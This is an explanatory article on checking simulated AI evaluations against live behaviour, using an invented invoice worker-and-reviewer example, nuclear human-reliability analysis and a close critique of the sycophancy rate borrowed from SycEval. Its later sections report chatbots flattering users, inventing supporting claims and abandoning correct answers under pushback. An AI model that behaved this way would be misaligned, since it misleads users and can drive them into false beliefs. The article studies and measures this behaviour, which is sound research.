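# Checking simulated AI evaluations against live model behaviour: error rates taken from published studies

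## What is a simulated evaluation, and what would it mean for it to match live behaviour?

In an evaluation of an AI system, researchers give the system tasks, record what it does and score the results. A simulated evaluation uses a stand-in for at least one part of the situation the researchers want to learn about. That part may be the AI model itself, the person who talks to it, the software it operates, or the whole stream of requests that reaches it after release. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or agents, which are LLMs that can use tools such as databases and act over many steps.

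The word "simulation" covers practices that have little in common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a virtual environment in which several real agents act. In psychometrics, the science of testing people, a simulation study often means a Monte Carlo study, as *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) notes. In a Monte Carlo study, a computer draws the data at random from a statistical model, and no real person takes the test.

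### What the stand-in replaces

A parametric simulation runs no LLM and instead generates the model's behaviour from random draws with set probabilities. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used one to test whether a chatbot that flatters its users can lead them into false beliefs. On each turn, with probability π, the simulated chatbot picks the reply that most supports what the user has just said, whether or not it is true. Otherwise, it truthfully reports a fact picked at random. The simulated user is an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For π, Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and colleagues (2025), who measured 50% to 70% across a range of leading models, and they treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They chose the remaining settings arbitrarily, within what they considered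 plausible.

Other studies keep the real model and simulate the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) had LLM-generated customers chat with the actual support agent that the digital bank Nubank uses for payment cards. (Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.) The study also simulates the tools. When the agent tries to look up a record, the simulator intercepts the request and returns a made-up answer, so the study doesn't test the bank's own systems.

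Recorded outputs can also stand in for tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model works through an old investigation and receives exactly the tool outputs that the old model received. The recording is limited to outputs for the tool calls the old model made. A "live" replay runs the old plan against today's systems, which have changed since the original run. Recorded conversations can similarly be used to simulate a whole deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past user conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

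A run is live if the actual model produces the behaviour under study, whoever or whatever it is interacting with. In Nubank's simulated conversations, therefore, the model is live and only the customer is simulated. Published error rates matter mainly for parametric simulation, in which a program draws a model's mistakes at random using a borrowed rate. A model that actually runs makes its own mistakes, so nobody has to supply a rate. However, the best-documented checks against reality come from studies that ran a real model. A company that simulates its own product can compare the simulation with real use, as Nubank and OpenAI both did. Such a comparison can show that simulated customers resemble real ones, but it does not validate a parametric simulation.

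### Why researchers simulate

Money and time are the most obvious reasons. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) severely criticises current agent testing but grants that interacting with real people is expensive and slow at the scale an evaluation needs. LLM calls also take money and time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) took Schelling's simulation of residential segregation and replaced the programmed rule that classifies a neighbour as similar or different with calls to an LLM. The dynamics stayed the same, but the running time rose significantly. Classifying a neighbour is a very easy decision, so the result tells us little about harder ones.

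Simulated conversations cost little enough that researchers can run them in large numbers. Chandra and colleagues tested eleven values of π, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each, which makes eleven million chatbot replies for a single version of their bot. Nubank's team tested 29 configurations of its agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Running that search with live customers would have been impractical and would have exposed them to every bad configuration.

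Studying rare events is a more doubtful reason to use simulation. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a researcher needs about 30,000 runs. A parametric simulation can complete that many almost instantly, but it can only produce failures that arise from what someone has built into it. Real agents in a virtual environment can fail in unexpected ways, but each run costs money. Reid and colleagues warn against taking the absence of a failure in such runs as evidence that it cannot happen. For rare failures, they prefer to cause trouble deliberately, for example by breaking a tool or adding a malfunctioning agent.

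Researchers also use simulations when they cannot observe the real system. People outside an AI company cannot see its production logs, and they may also lack access to a model that is unreleased or has been withdrawn. A published figure is then their only evidence of the model's behaviour. In other cases the system does not exist yet, and Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, explicitly includes proposed systems among those a simulation may represent. Sargent also says that a high degree of confidence in a simulation is usually out of reach when nobody can collect data on the real system. Simulations are therefore often hardest to check in the situations where they are most attractive.

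### A worker and a reviewer

In this invented example, a company uses one model, the worker, to copy figures from invoices into a database, and a second model, the reviewer, to check every item. The worker gets 20% of items wrong. The reviewer misses 30% of those errors, and the company corrects the rest. Out of 100 items, the worker gets 20 wrong and the reviewer misses 6 of those, so 6% of items reach the user with errors.

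A few lines of Python arrive at the same figure by drawing random numbers:

```python
import random

def reaches_user_wrong():
    worker_errs = random.random() < 0.20
    reviewer_misses = random.random() < 0.30
    return worker_errs and reviewer_misses

n = 100_000
print(sum(reaches_user_wrong() for _ in range(n)) / n)
```

Each call to `random.random()` gives a number between 0 and 1, which falls below 0.20 one time in five. An item counts as wrong for the user only if the worker errs and the reviewer misses the error. With 100,000 items, the printed result will be between about 0.0585 and 0.0615 95% of the time, and a larger `n` narrows this range around 0.06.

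Multiplying 0.20 by 0.30 doesn't require a program, but one becomes useful when the reviewer can send items back, the worker tries again and a human takes over after the third failure, because the formula for that is tedious to derive and easy to get wrong. Even the short version of the program assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct item, that every caught error is properly corrected, and that all errors are equally easy to miss. Raising `n` does not remove these assumptions.

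The numbers 0.20 and 0.30 are the simulation's parameters, the inputs required to run it. If the company took the 20% from a paper, it is a published rate, meaning an error or behaviour rate that earlier work reports for a stated model, task and scoring method. The target setting is the situation the company wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is its own two models working on its invoices under its conditions.

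Suppose a programmer types `>` instead of `<` in the worker's line. The worker then errs on 80% of items, and the program prints about 0.24. Finding this mistake is part of verification, which means checking that the code does what its author intended. Verification doesn't check whether 20% was the right error rate to begin with.

*A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) reproduces the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' definition of calibration as the adjustment of a model's parameters to improve its agreement with experimental data. If the company runs its worker on 200 invoices, finds 52 of them wrong and changes the worker's simulated error rate from 0.20 to 0.26, it has calibrated the simulation, whose output rises to 7.8%. Validation tests that output against live data that the calibration did not use. Here, the company would run the worker and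 reviewer together on new invoices and count the wrong items that get past both. If it reused the calibration data, agreement may show only that the adjustment worked. Nubank's team split 8,000 real conversations in half, using one half to configure its simulators and the other to test them.

Sargent defines validity relative to a purpose and a set of conditions, so a simulation can be valid under some conditions and invalid under others. For example, adding invoices in a second language would mean checking validity again. The account of validation in *Grounds for trust* (2019) therefore includes a step that is easy to skip. After comparing the simulation with measurements, researchers have to extend the comparison to the conditions of intended use and judge whether the simulation is accurate enough there. Sargent also says that the input data, which here include published error rates, must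 separately be shown to be adequate and correct.

### Four things a match could mean

Suppose the company tries three designs, first in the simulation with its original parameters and then live. The numbers, again invented, are the share of items that are wrong when they reach the user.

| Design | Simulated | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 20% | 26% |
| Worker and reviewer | 6% | 11% |
| More expensive worker, no reviewer | 10% | 9% |

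Whether the simulation matched live behaviour depends on what the company wanted from it. The simulated error rates are inaccurate, especially for the worker and reviewer together, where the live rate is nearly double the simulated one. The simulation does correctly show that adding a reviewer and buying a better worker each reduce errors compared with the worker alone, so it was good enough for deciding whether a reviewer would help. But it ranks those two improvements in the wrong order, so a company that used it to choose between them bought the worse one.

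Anyone who has to say how many users will receive a wrong item needs the simulated and live rates to agree in absolute terms. Caban calls for this standard when comparing an agent's success with simulated and real users, and recommends a statistic that measures agreement in value, not just consistency of ranking. Williams and colleagues call it the most ambitious measure of success, and point out that good agreement in rates would also give the right direction. This holds as long as the designs differ by more than the error in the rates. If the simulation gives 6.0% and 5.5% for two designs and the live rates are 5.6% and 6.1%, both estimates are close but the order is reversed.

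A simulation used to screen candidates doesn't have to match live behaviour as closely. Alcobaça and colleagues consider exact replication of production figures unnecessary, because their simulation only has to reveal differences large enough to affect a decision, and a live experiment then settles the rest. This seems reasonable when a live experiment does follow. But it helps to know how many designs were ranked, because a simulator can get a short ranking right by chance. Four designs can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a simulator with no information would get the whole order right about once in 24 attempts.

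Direction is the weakest numerical standard, and Sargent observes that experts can often judge it beforehand. Claims about direction may also have been tested only within a simulation. Chandra and colleagues report that changing the user's initial belief or the confidence threshold shifts the overall rate of delusion but not the relative patterns between conditions. This makes the result more robust within their simulation, but a comparison with real chatbots and real users would still be needed to show that the pattern holds outside it.

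The choice between strict and loose standards is older than LLMs. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tested whether one simulation of cultural change could reproduce the results of another. They required that statistical tests be unable to distinguish the two sets of results, and conceded that this was rather strict, since one could argue that matching ordinal patterns was enough. Some of their tests compared only ten runs of each program. Samples that small often fail to reveal a moderate difference, so "indistinguishable" can mean either close agreement or too few runs.

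Matching the live mechanism is different from all of these, because the numbers can agree even when the mechanisms differ. Suppose the live worker errs on only 12% of invoices and the live reviewer misses half of the errors. The result is 6%, exactly as in the simulation. If the company then removes the reviewer, the simulation predicts 20% wrong items, but the company gets 12%. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, make this criticism of simulations that use LLMs to imitate social behaviour. They use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who notes that two sticks with logarithmic scales will multiply correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. They argue that a model that reproduces only the output cannot be used to test interventions, because it lacks the causal structure on which an intervention acts.

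Taken strictly, that would disqualify every parametric simulation, because no LLM draws a number to determine whether it makes a mistake. But Zhao and colleagues allow a level of abstraction that suits the purpose. For the invoice company, it would be enough if the program matched how often the worker and the reviewer each fail, and how the failures of one depend on those of the other. *A Review & Framework for Modeling Complex Engineered System Development Processes* (2021) distinguishes microvalidation, which checks the behaviours and mechanisms that go into a simulation against their real counterparts, from macrovalidation, which checks the results that come out. The 6% in the example would pass macrovalidation but fail microvalidation.

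Even a single kind of match can be measured in several ways. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares simulated with observed rates of cooperation over time and reports, among other measures, the point-by-point error, the difference in long-run average and the correlation. A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a simulated series that is always ten percentage points too high correlates perfectly with the real one. Sargent therefore wants modellers to set the required accuracy before they build the model, or very early in the work, when nobody yet knows which measure will look best.

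## How do researchers justify parameters taken from the literature?

Suppose the invoice company has not yet run its worker and takes the 20% error rate from a paper about another model reading other documents. Few researchers would defend such a number as exact for their own setting. They argue instead that their conclusion can be right even if the number is wrong, because it holds over a wide range of values, because it only ranks designs that share the number, or because nobody can measure the true value yet. These can all be good arguments, but none supports a statement such as "6% of items will reach the user with errors".

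### A rough value, varied over its whole range

On this argument, the published rate only has to show that the behaviour is neither negligible nor universal. The researcher then runs the simulation at many values and reports where the conclusion holds. If the reviewer cuts errors at every worker error rate from 5% to 60%, it doesn't matter whether the paper's 20% should have been 26%. Chandra and colleagues did this with the sycophancy rate of their simulated chatbot. Such a sweep can establish the direction of an effect and that it occurs throughout a range, but its size in practice still depends on where in the range the real system lies.

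Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, apply the same reasoning to a number that is not an error rate. They simulate a market in which AI companies compete on benchmark scores, and ask what changes when the people who run the benchmarks keep the questions and scoring weights private. The simulation runs no AI models. Instead, it represents each company's abilities, such as reasoning and coding, with six numbers, and calculates a benchmark score as a weighted sum of them plus random noise. It also requires a value for the similarity between private and public scoring weights, where 1 means they are identical. Dave and colleagues chose 0.95 and 0.85, based on correlations they computed from the research organisation Epoch AI's benchmark data and on an earlier study of score inflation. As they lowered the similarity from 1 to 0.95 and then 0.85, the gap between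 published score and user satisfaction moved steadily in one direction for each benchmark. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the exact value in that range, although these three values don't show what would happen at a similarity of 0.5.

A sweep tests only the parameters someone chose to vary. For example, the worker might copy nearly every invoice correctly but fail on all invoices from one supplier, while the reviewer has the same trouble with that supplier's layout and passes them all. If the program draws the two models' mistakes independently, varying the worker's error rate from 0% to 100% will never reproduce this pattern. This is a structural error, meaning one that comes from the simulation's assumptions and remains even when every rate is right. An honestly reported sweep can also be too inconclusive to use. If the simulated share of wrong items runs from 1% to 40% across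 the plausible range, the company still needs a measurement.

### Comparing designs that share the same rates

A researcher who only wants to know which design is better can argue that an inaccurate rate affects all the designs alike, so the inaccuracy cancels out. Sometimes it cancels exactly. For example, if one reviewer misses 30% of a worker's errors, another misses 50%, and neither ever spoils a correct item, the first lets through three-fifths as many errors as the second, whatever the worker's error rate. The company can choose between them without knowing that rate, provided that the 30% and 50% also hold for that worker's errors.

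The argument fails when the shared rate affects the designs differently. Suppose the company is deciding whether to use the reviewer at all, and the reviewer misses 30% of errors but also makes 5% of the correct items wrong. In this invented case, the share of items that end up wrong is as follows.

| Worker's error rate | Worker alone | Worker and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
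| 5% | 5% | 6.25% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.5% |

The reviewer halves the errors when the worker's error rate is 20%, but increases them when it is 5%, because there are then few errors to catch and many correct items to spoil. If *m* is the share of errors the reviewer misses and *s* the share of correct items it spoils, the designs with and without a reviewer produce the same number of errors when the worker's error rate is *s* / (1 − *m* + *s*), which here is 6.7%. If a company took its 20% from a paper about an older, weaker model, its own worker's error rate could easily be below 6.7%, and adding the reviewer would then increase errors.

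The break-even value is often the most useful result of a comparative simulation. With it, the published rate only needs to be accurate enough to show that the real worker's rate is clearly above or below 6.7%. But the break-even value also depends on other published rates. It falls to 1.4% if the reviewer spoils 1% of correct items, and rises to 12.5% if the reviewer spoils 10%. Changing one rate at a time while keeping the others at their published values would hide this.

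Repeating a simulation doesn't test its assumptions either. When Dave and colleagues switched from public to private benchmarks, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten of their 13 benchmarks and widened on three. It widened on those three in all ten runs in which LLMs played the companies' strategy teams. The researchers then changed the set of benchmarks present at the start of the simulation, which is the same in the public and private conditions. When this opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gap on two of the three (Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning) never widened in the version where fixed rules replace the LLMs. The ten repetitions had shown that the result was not due to chance, but they had all used the same opening set. Dave and colleagues therefore present their results as hypotheses, not as predictions about any real market.

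### When nobody can measure the live system

If researchers don't have access to the real system, they can check the simulation against reference results, such as published measurements of similar systems, technical documentation and existing code. There is a strong case for this when a decision can't wait. An engineer who must choose a data-centre design before the chips are on sale is better off with a simulation whose assumptions are all documented in such sources than with a guess, and a colleague who disagrees can at least find the assumption in question.

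In *Simthesizer*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish unusually clearly between validating a simulator against measurements and validating it against prior work. Their framework uses a coding agent to extend a simulator of LLM serving systems, the hardware and software that run a model and return its answers to users. The simulator predicts the speed of such a system, not the quality of the answers. Where measurements of the real system exist, the researchers use "trace-guided validation". They run the simulator under the same workload, settings and hardware as the real system, and compare overall speed and internal signals such as queue length. For unreleased hardware or new techniques, they use "reference-guided validation". The agent derives criteria from prior work and existing implementations, checks whether the simulator meets them under comparable conditions, and lists the assumptions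 that remain unresolved. Kim and colleagues state that this does not establish empirical agreement with the target system.

One of their examples shows how comparing a simulation with measurements can expose a mistake. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens (fragments of words) and a large model checks them all in one pass, which saves time if it accepts most of them. The number accepted depends on the models and the text. The simulator draws this number at random from an empirical distribution, which is the closest thing in the system to a borrowed behaviour rate. The first version of the simulation overestimated the real system's throughput by 13.4%. The error came from the agent's code, not the acceptance distribution. The code had counted the full checking work only for the large model's last layer and too little for the others. After the correction, the simulation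 underestimated total throughput by 4.7%. A check against published results might have exposed the same mistake, but only if they came from a system similar enough for a 13% gap to look suspicious.

Reference results can support the claim that a simulation is consistent with what people know about similar systems. This support is weaker for model behaviour than for speed, because engineers can expect an operation to take about the same time whenever it runs on a given chip, while a model's error rate can change with the wording of the task. The check can also be circular. If the company takes the worker's 20% error rate from a paper and then confirms that its simulation reproduces the same paper's overall result, some of the agreement comes from having used the paper's own figure. Once the company can send requests to the worker, live measurement is possible, and its only remaining reason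 for relying on published rates is that it has not yet paid to test the worker on 200 invoices.

### Handbook rates in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have borrowed human error rates for about half a century. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely plant operators are to fail at an action that safety depends on. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook's tables give probabilities for errors such as misreading a display, omitting a valve when following a written procedure, or failing to notice a colleague's mistake.

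Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that most of their probabilities are what they call derived data. Some are extrapolated from related measurements, a few of which are only marginally related, and others are their own judgement. They call this regrettable. They consider the probabilities adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons among plants, which is again the argument from shared assumptions. They also say that readers cannot look up a figure in their book and apply it directly to a problem.

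The reader has to adjust the figure instead. The analyst divides a job into steps, finds the probability of error for each step and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, experience, and the quality of the displays and instructions, which HRA calls performance shaping factors. The analyst then accounts for dependence, the effect of one failure on the chance of another. Suppose a second operator would normally overlook a closed valve 1% of the time. If the first operator has already overlooked it, the analyst chooses one of THERP's five levels, from "zero dependence", which leaves the figure at 1%, to "complete dependence", which raises it to 100%. Finally, the analyst estimates the chance that somebody notices the error and corrects it in time.

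SPAR-H, a simpler method, reduces most of this to multiplication. NRC guidance tells the analyst to classify the task as diagnosis, action or both, rate the performance shaping factors, calculate the modified probability and then account for dependence. With invented numbers, a base rate of 1%, a multiplier of 5 for high stress and a multiplier of 2 for a poor display give 10%. The multipliers need as much justification as the base rate. SPAR-H's developers related theirs to THERP and other sources where they could, and used expert judgement to fill the gaps. The invoice company would face the same difficulty if it doubled its borrowed 20% because its scans are blurry. Unless somebody has measured how blur affects a comparable model, the multiplier of 2 is also a borrowed number and has less evidence behind it than the 20%.

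Swain and Guttmann expected their handbook to be misused. They warn that inexperienced analysts tend to ignore how operators influence each other and to assume that people follow instructions. Both mistakes make the estimates too optimistic. They also cite the Danish reliability expert Jens Rasmussen, who compared such a handbook to a surgical manual for a ship's captain, which is useful for quite a lot but does not replace a surgeon.

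### Fourteen crews in Halden

For decades, researchers mostly compared human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with one another, which can reveal disagreement but not which method is right. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* emphasises that the study at Halden in Norway instead compared the methods with data. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives the overall results. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator. They faced an easy and a hard version of two accidents, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply that feeds the generators. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions, covering 15 ways a crew could fail. The people who evaluated the predictions didn't yet know how the crews had done, and the people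 who analysed the crews' performance didn't know the predictions.

All the teams received the same detailed descriptions but still disagreed widely. For the tube rupture, predictions for the same event differed on average by a factor of about a hundred, even after the organisers excluded the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, the factor was around ten or slightly more, but some of the improvement may be due to learning, since the teams had already seen the earlier results. These were specialists who adjusted their rates with care, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt claims that a borrowed rate is "right to an order of magnitude".

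The most serious errors were on the hardest events, for which many teams gave probabilities that were too low. One team predicted a 2.5% chance of failure for an event in which every crew failed. It had used a simplified form of THERP and assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had opened the right procedure, so its figure covered only slips in carrying out the steps. Other teams correctly identified what would make an event difficult but did not raise the probability to match. The simplified form of THERP is meant to be cautious, and NRC found that no method was consistently too high or too low. These findings undermine another common defence of a borrowed rate, that it is pessimistic and therefore safe.

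The evidence supported the comparative claim somewhat better. Taken together, the predictions mostly followed the difficulty of the events, and the hard versions of the scenarios generally received higher probabilities than the easy ones. Individual analyses were less reliable. They often ranked the events in an order that did not match the crews' difficulties, and some gave nearly the same probability to very easy and very hard events. An analyst who uses one method to rank two designs is relying on an individual analysis rather than the average of 14.

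The adjustment for dependence went wrong in the opposite direction. In the hard version of the water-loss accident, seven of the ten crews that could be analysed failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators ran dry. Most teams used THERP's dependence rules and predicted that such crews would probably also struggle to start the cooling before the reactor core was damaged, but all seven started it in time. NRC explains that the usual rules are based on static facts, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure, and leave out the new information that reaches the crew as the accident develops.

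The study's crews all came from a single plant, and there were too few of them to show much about rare errors. When none of 14 crews fails, the study's 90% range for the true failure probability runs from about 0.01% to 13%, so predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can all be "consistent with the data". The evidence is much stronger for the events that many crews failed, which is where the predictions were too optimistic. The study also could not fully separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team that used it. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn about THERP itself, but it matters less to anyone borrowing a rate, because they also depend on the skill of whoever applies it.

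The analysts did better at describing how crews would fail. Those who described in detail what could go wrong often anticipated what the crews actually did, but their probabilities were not necessarily better. A simulated study that borrows its error rates may likewise be more trustworthy about which failures to look for than about how often they occur. The NRC has since compiled human-error data from an extensive literature review for its newer method, IDHEAS-G, and has documented how it generalises them. The compilation separates the data by type, including operational records, simulator data, experiments and expert judgement, so a user can see whether a number comes from observation or opinion.

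### Drawing the parameters at random as well

Health economists face a similar problem when they model what a treatment will cost and achieve over decades, using rates from trials that lasted a few years and enrolled other patients. In 2012, two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, published joint good-practice reports on parameter uncertainty and validation, among other topics. The guidance on uncertainty says that modellers should give a poorly known parameter a very wide range, and that a lack of information does not justify leaving it out of the analysis. It adds that raising and lowering every input by an arbitrary 50% shows how sensitive the model is, but not how uncertain the answer is.

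The field's standard tool is probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The modeller gives each uncertain parameter a distribution, draws all of them together many times and counts how often each option comes out best. For the reviewer that spoils correct items, suppose the worker's error rate is equally likely to be anything from 2% to 20%, the share of spoiled items is equally likely to be anything from 1% to 10%, and the reviewer still misses 30% of errors. The reviewer then improves the result in about 71% of the combinations. This is more useful to the company than knowing only that the reviewer halves errors at the published rate, and it shows that a trial run would be worth paying for. However, the 71% depends on the chosen ranges, and the method is no better than a simple sweep at detecting structural errors.

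The guidance distinguishes validating a model on the data used to build it from validating it on new data. The invoice company has to make the same distinction once it has calibrated its simulation.

### What to state for each parameter

Readers can judge a borrowed rate only if the study gives enough detail about it. Dave and colleagues label each structural assumption in their simulation as calibrated, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated, and they note that the benchmark weights, on which every score depends, are stipulated. These labels help readers find the weak points quickly. A published rate needs more detail than a label, as in this invented entry for the worker.

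| Item | Entry for the worker's error rate |
|---|---|
| Value and range tested | 20%; varied from 2% to 40% |
| Source | The paper, and the exact result within it |
| Model and date | Name and version of the model, tested in March 2025 |
| Task | Copying totals from scanned English receipts |
| Grader | A program that required an exact match |
| Sample size | 10 errors in 50 receipts |
| Reason for transfer | Same kind of field and similar scan quality; invoices are longer, so the rate may be too low |

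The entry should name the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as an error. A program that demands an exact match would count "1,200.00" as wrong where the correct answer is "1200", though the company's database might accept both. The entry should also include the date, because companies update models, sometimes under the same name. It should give the number of errors and the number of cases tested, not only a percentage. An error rate of 20% has a 95% range of about 11% to 33% if it comes from 10 errors in 50 receipts, and about 18% to 23% if it comes from 200 errors in 1,000. These ranges account only for sampling error in the original test, so the true rate on the company's invoices can lie well outside them.

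Authors will find the last row, on transfer, the hardest to fill in. Transfer means using a rate from one setting as the parameter for another. To justify it, authors should name the differences they know about between the settings and say which way each would push the rate. Writing that the figure is "widely used in the literature" is not enough. If they chose the figure because they could find no closer one, they should write that in the row and give the value at which their conclusion would change.

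## What does a published error rate measure?

A published error rate is the number of events counted as errors divided by the number of cases examined. A researcher who borrows the rate also adopts the original study's decisions about what counts as an error and which cases to include. For example, the simulation of a flattering chatbot by Chandra and colleagues uses a sycophancy rate borrowed from an experiment. The experimenters counted something slightly different from what the simulation needs, and some of its conclusions are much more sensitive to this difference than others.

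### The simulated conversation

The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes. A conversation lasts 100 rounds of four steps each.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
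2. The chatbot draws two facts that the user can't see. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one claim about these facts. With probability π, it makes the claim that most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports honestly.

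With these settings, every claim shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. A single claim for the falsehood lowers the user's confidence in the truth from 50% to 40%. Once the user has heard 12 more claims for the falsehood than against it, they are over 99% confident in it, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Flattery makes this more likely through feedback. If a few early facts happen to favour the falsehood, the user becomes more inclined to voice it, and the chatbot then supports it.

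For each of the eleven values of π from 0 to 1, Chandra and colleagues recorded the share of the 10,000 conversations that ended in such a spiral. With that many conversations, chance moves the result by at most about one percentage point either way. At π = 0 the share is very small but not zero, because even an honest chatbot occasionally draws a long run of misleading facts. At π = 1 it is one half, because the chatbot backs whatever opinion the user voiced first. The researchers also tested a chatbot that makes random claims with probability π, regardless of the user's opinion. For a trusting user, the flattering chatbot causes more spirals than the random one at every π above zero, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false claims.

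### What SycEval counted

Chandra and colleagues take their 50% to 70% for π from an experiment on real models. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. A version of GPT-4o graded each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers then challenged the models with rebuttals, which argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

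Each question came with eight rebuttals, at four levels of strength and in two forms. The levels ranged from a bare contradiction to a made-up citation with an abstract. One form followed the model's answer in the same conversation, and the other raised the objection in advance, in a separate conversation. The grader also labelled the new answers, and Fanous and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic whenever the label changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

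The study used 24,000 rebuttals and analysed 15,345 of the replies, excluding those in which the model declined to answer or missed the point. The label changed in 58.19% of the analysed replies. The paper's counts also give the split for each subject.

| Change after the rebuttal | All replies | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 43.5% | 53.3% | 29.3% |
| Right to wrong | 14.7% | 5.8% | 27.5% |
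| Either | 58.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |

About three-quarters of the changes were improvements. The overall rate was almost the same for mathematics and medicine, but harmful changes were nearly five times as common in medicine. Among the models, Gemini had the highest overall rate, at 62.5%, but the lowest rate of harmful changes, at 9.3%.

Fanous and colleagues counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right because they wanted to know how readily pushback moves a model, and they report the two separately. But a student who correctly tells a chatbot that its algebra is wrong wants it to change its answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reran the protocol on other models and scored only changes from right to wrong, because a change in the other direction is "not clearly an error".

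### Which of these numbers is π?

Counting only harmful changes lowers the overall rate from 58% to 14.7%. The rates are 9.3% for Gemini, 14.4% for ChatGPT and 18.3% for Claude, all far below the 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues cite.

But 14.7% is a share of all replies, including those where the model was wrong from the start. Fanous and colleagues do not report how many replies began from a correct answer. That share is at most 56.5%, because the other 43.5% went from wrong to right. The models therefore abandoned a correct answer in at least 26% of the cases where they started with one (14.7 / 56.5).

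Other researchers build this restriction into the test. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, keeps only the multi-turn conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Its rate therefore measures something different from SycEval's 27.5% for medicine, which is a share of all the medical replies, even though a reader could describe both as "the rate at which models give up correct medical answers". Restricting the count to harmful changes doesn't always produce a low number. Yang and colleagues found right-to-wrong rates of 42.6% to 67.9% in the finished versions of three small open models. They used different mathematics questions, a different grader and rebuttals written by a newer model, so their figures can't be used to correct SycEval's.

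In the simulation, π is the chance that the chatbot chooses its reply to please the user, and it is the same whether the user is right or wrong. Neither 15% nor 26% measures this. Some of SycEval's wrong-to-right changes are probably attempts to please, since a model that gives in to anybody who objects will also give in to people with a valid objection. Leaving those changes out makes the estimate of π too low. Other wrong-to-right changes happen because the model rechecks its answer and notices a mistake, and including those makes the estimate too high. The grader gives both kinds the same label, so the data don't distinguish them.

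Measuring changes in correctness can also miss flattery. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, told models that a wrong answer was right and counted how often they adopted it. GPT-4 did so in 80% of cases, including 54% where it had previously answered correctly and 17% where it swapped one wrong answer for another. SycEval's scoring would count those 17% as no change, because the answer was wrong both times.

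The settings also differ, because every reply in SycEval follows a challenge, while the simulated user only states an opinion, which may agree with what the chatbot just said. The simulation also makes a new random draw in every round, whereas the real models were fairly consistent. In 78.5% of four-rebuttal sequences, the model kept giving in, kept holding out or switched only once.

### What survives the mismatch

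For the trusting user, flattery increases the number of spirals in the simulation whether π is 15%, 26% or 58%. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot, meaning by more than chance would explain, at every value of π they tested above zero, starting at 10%.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the error rate used. Without the 100-round limit, the share of spirals can be calculated exactly, because the balance of claims for and against the falsehood is a random walk. It is about 6% at π = 0.147, 14% at 0.26 and 35% at 0.58. The limit lowers these figures somewhat, since some users would need more than 100 rounds to reach 99%. A reader who took 58% as the chance of a harmful reply, when the right figure was 14.7%, would overestimate the number of spirals about sixfold. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a slight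 increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users, but estimating how many people are affected requires knowing the size of the effect.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. One is a chatbot that can choose which facts to mention but can't invent any. The other is an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be flattering them and estimates π from its replies. With the informed user, whether there is any effect at all depends on the rate.

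| User | Chatbot | Values of π with significantly more spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | May invent facts | 0.1 and above |
| Trusting | True facts only | 0.1 and above |
| Informed | May invent facts | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Informed | True facts only | 0.2 and above |

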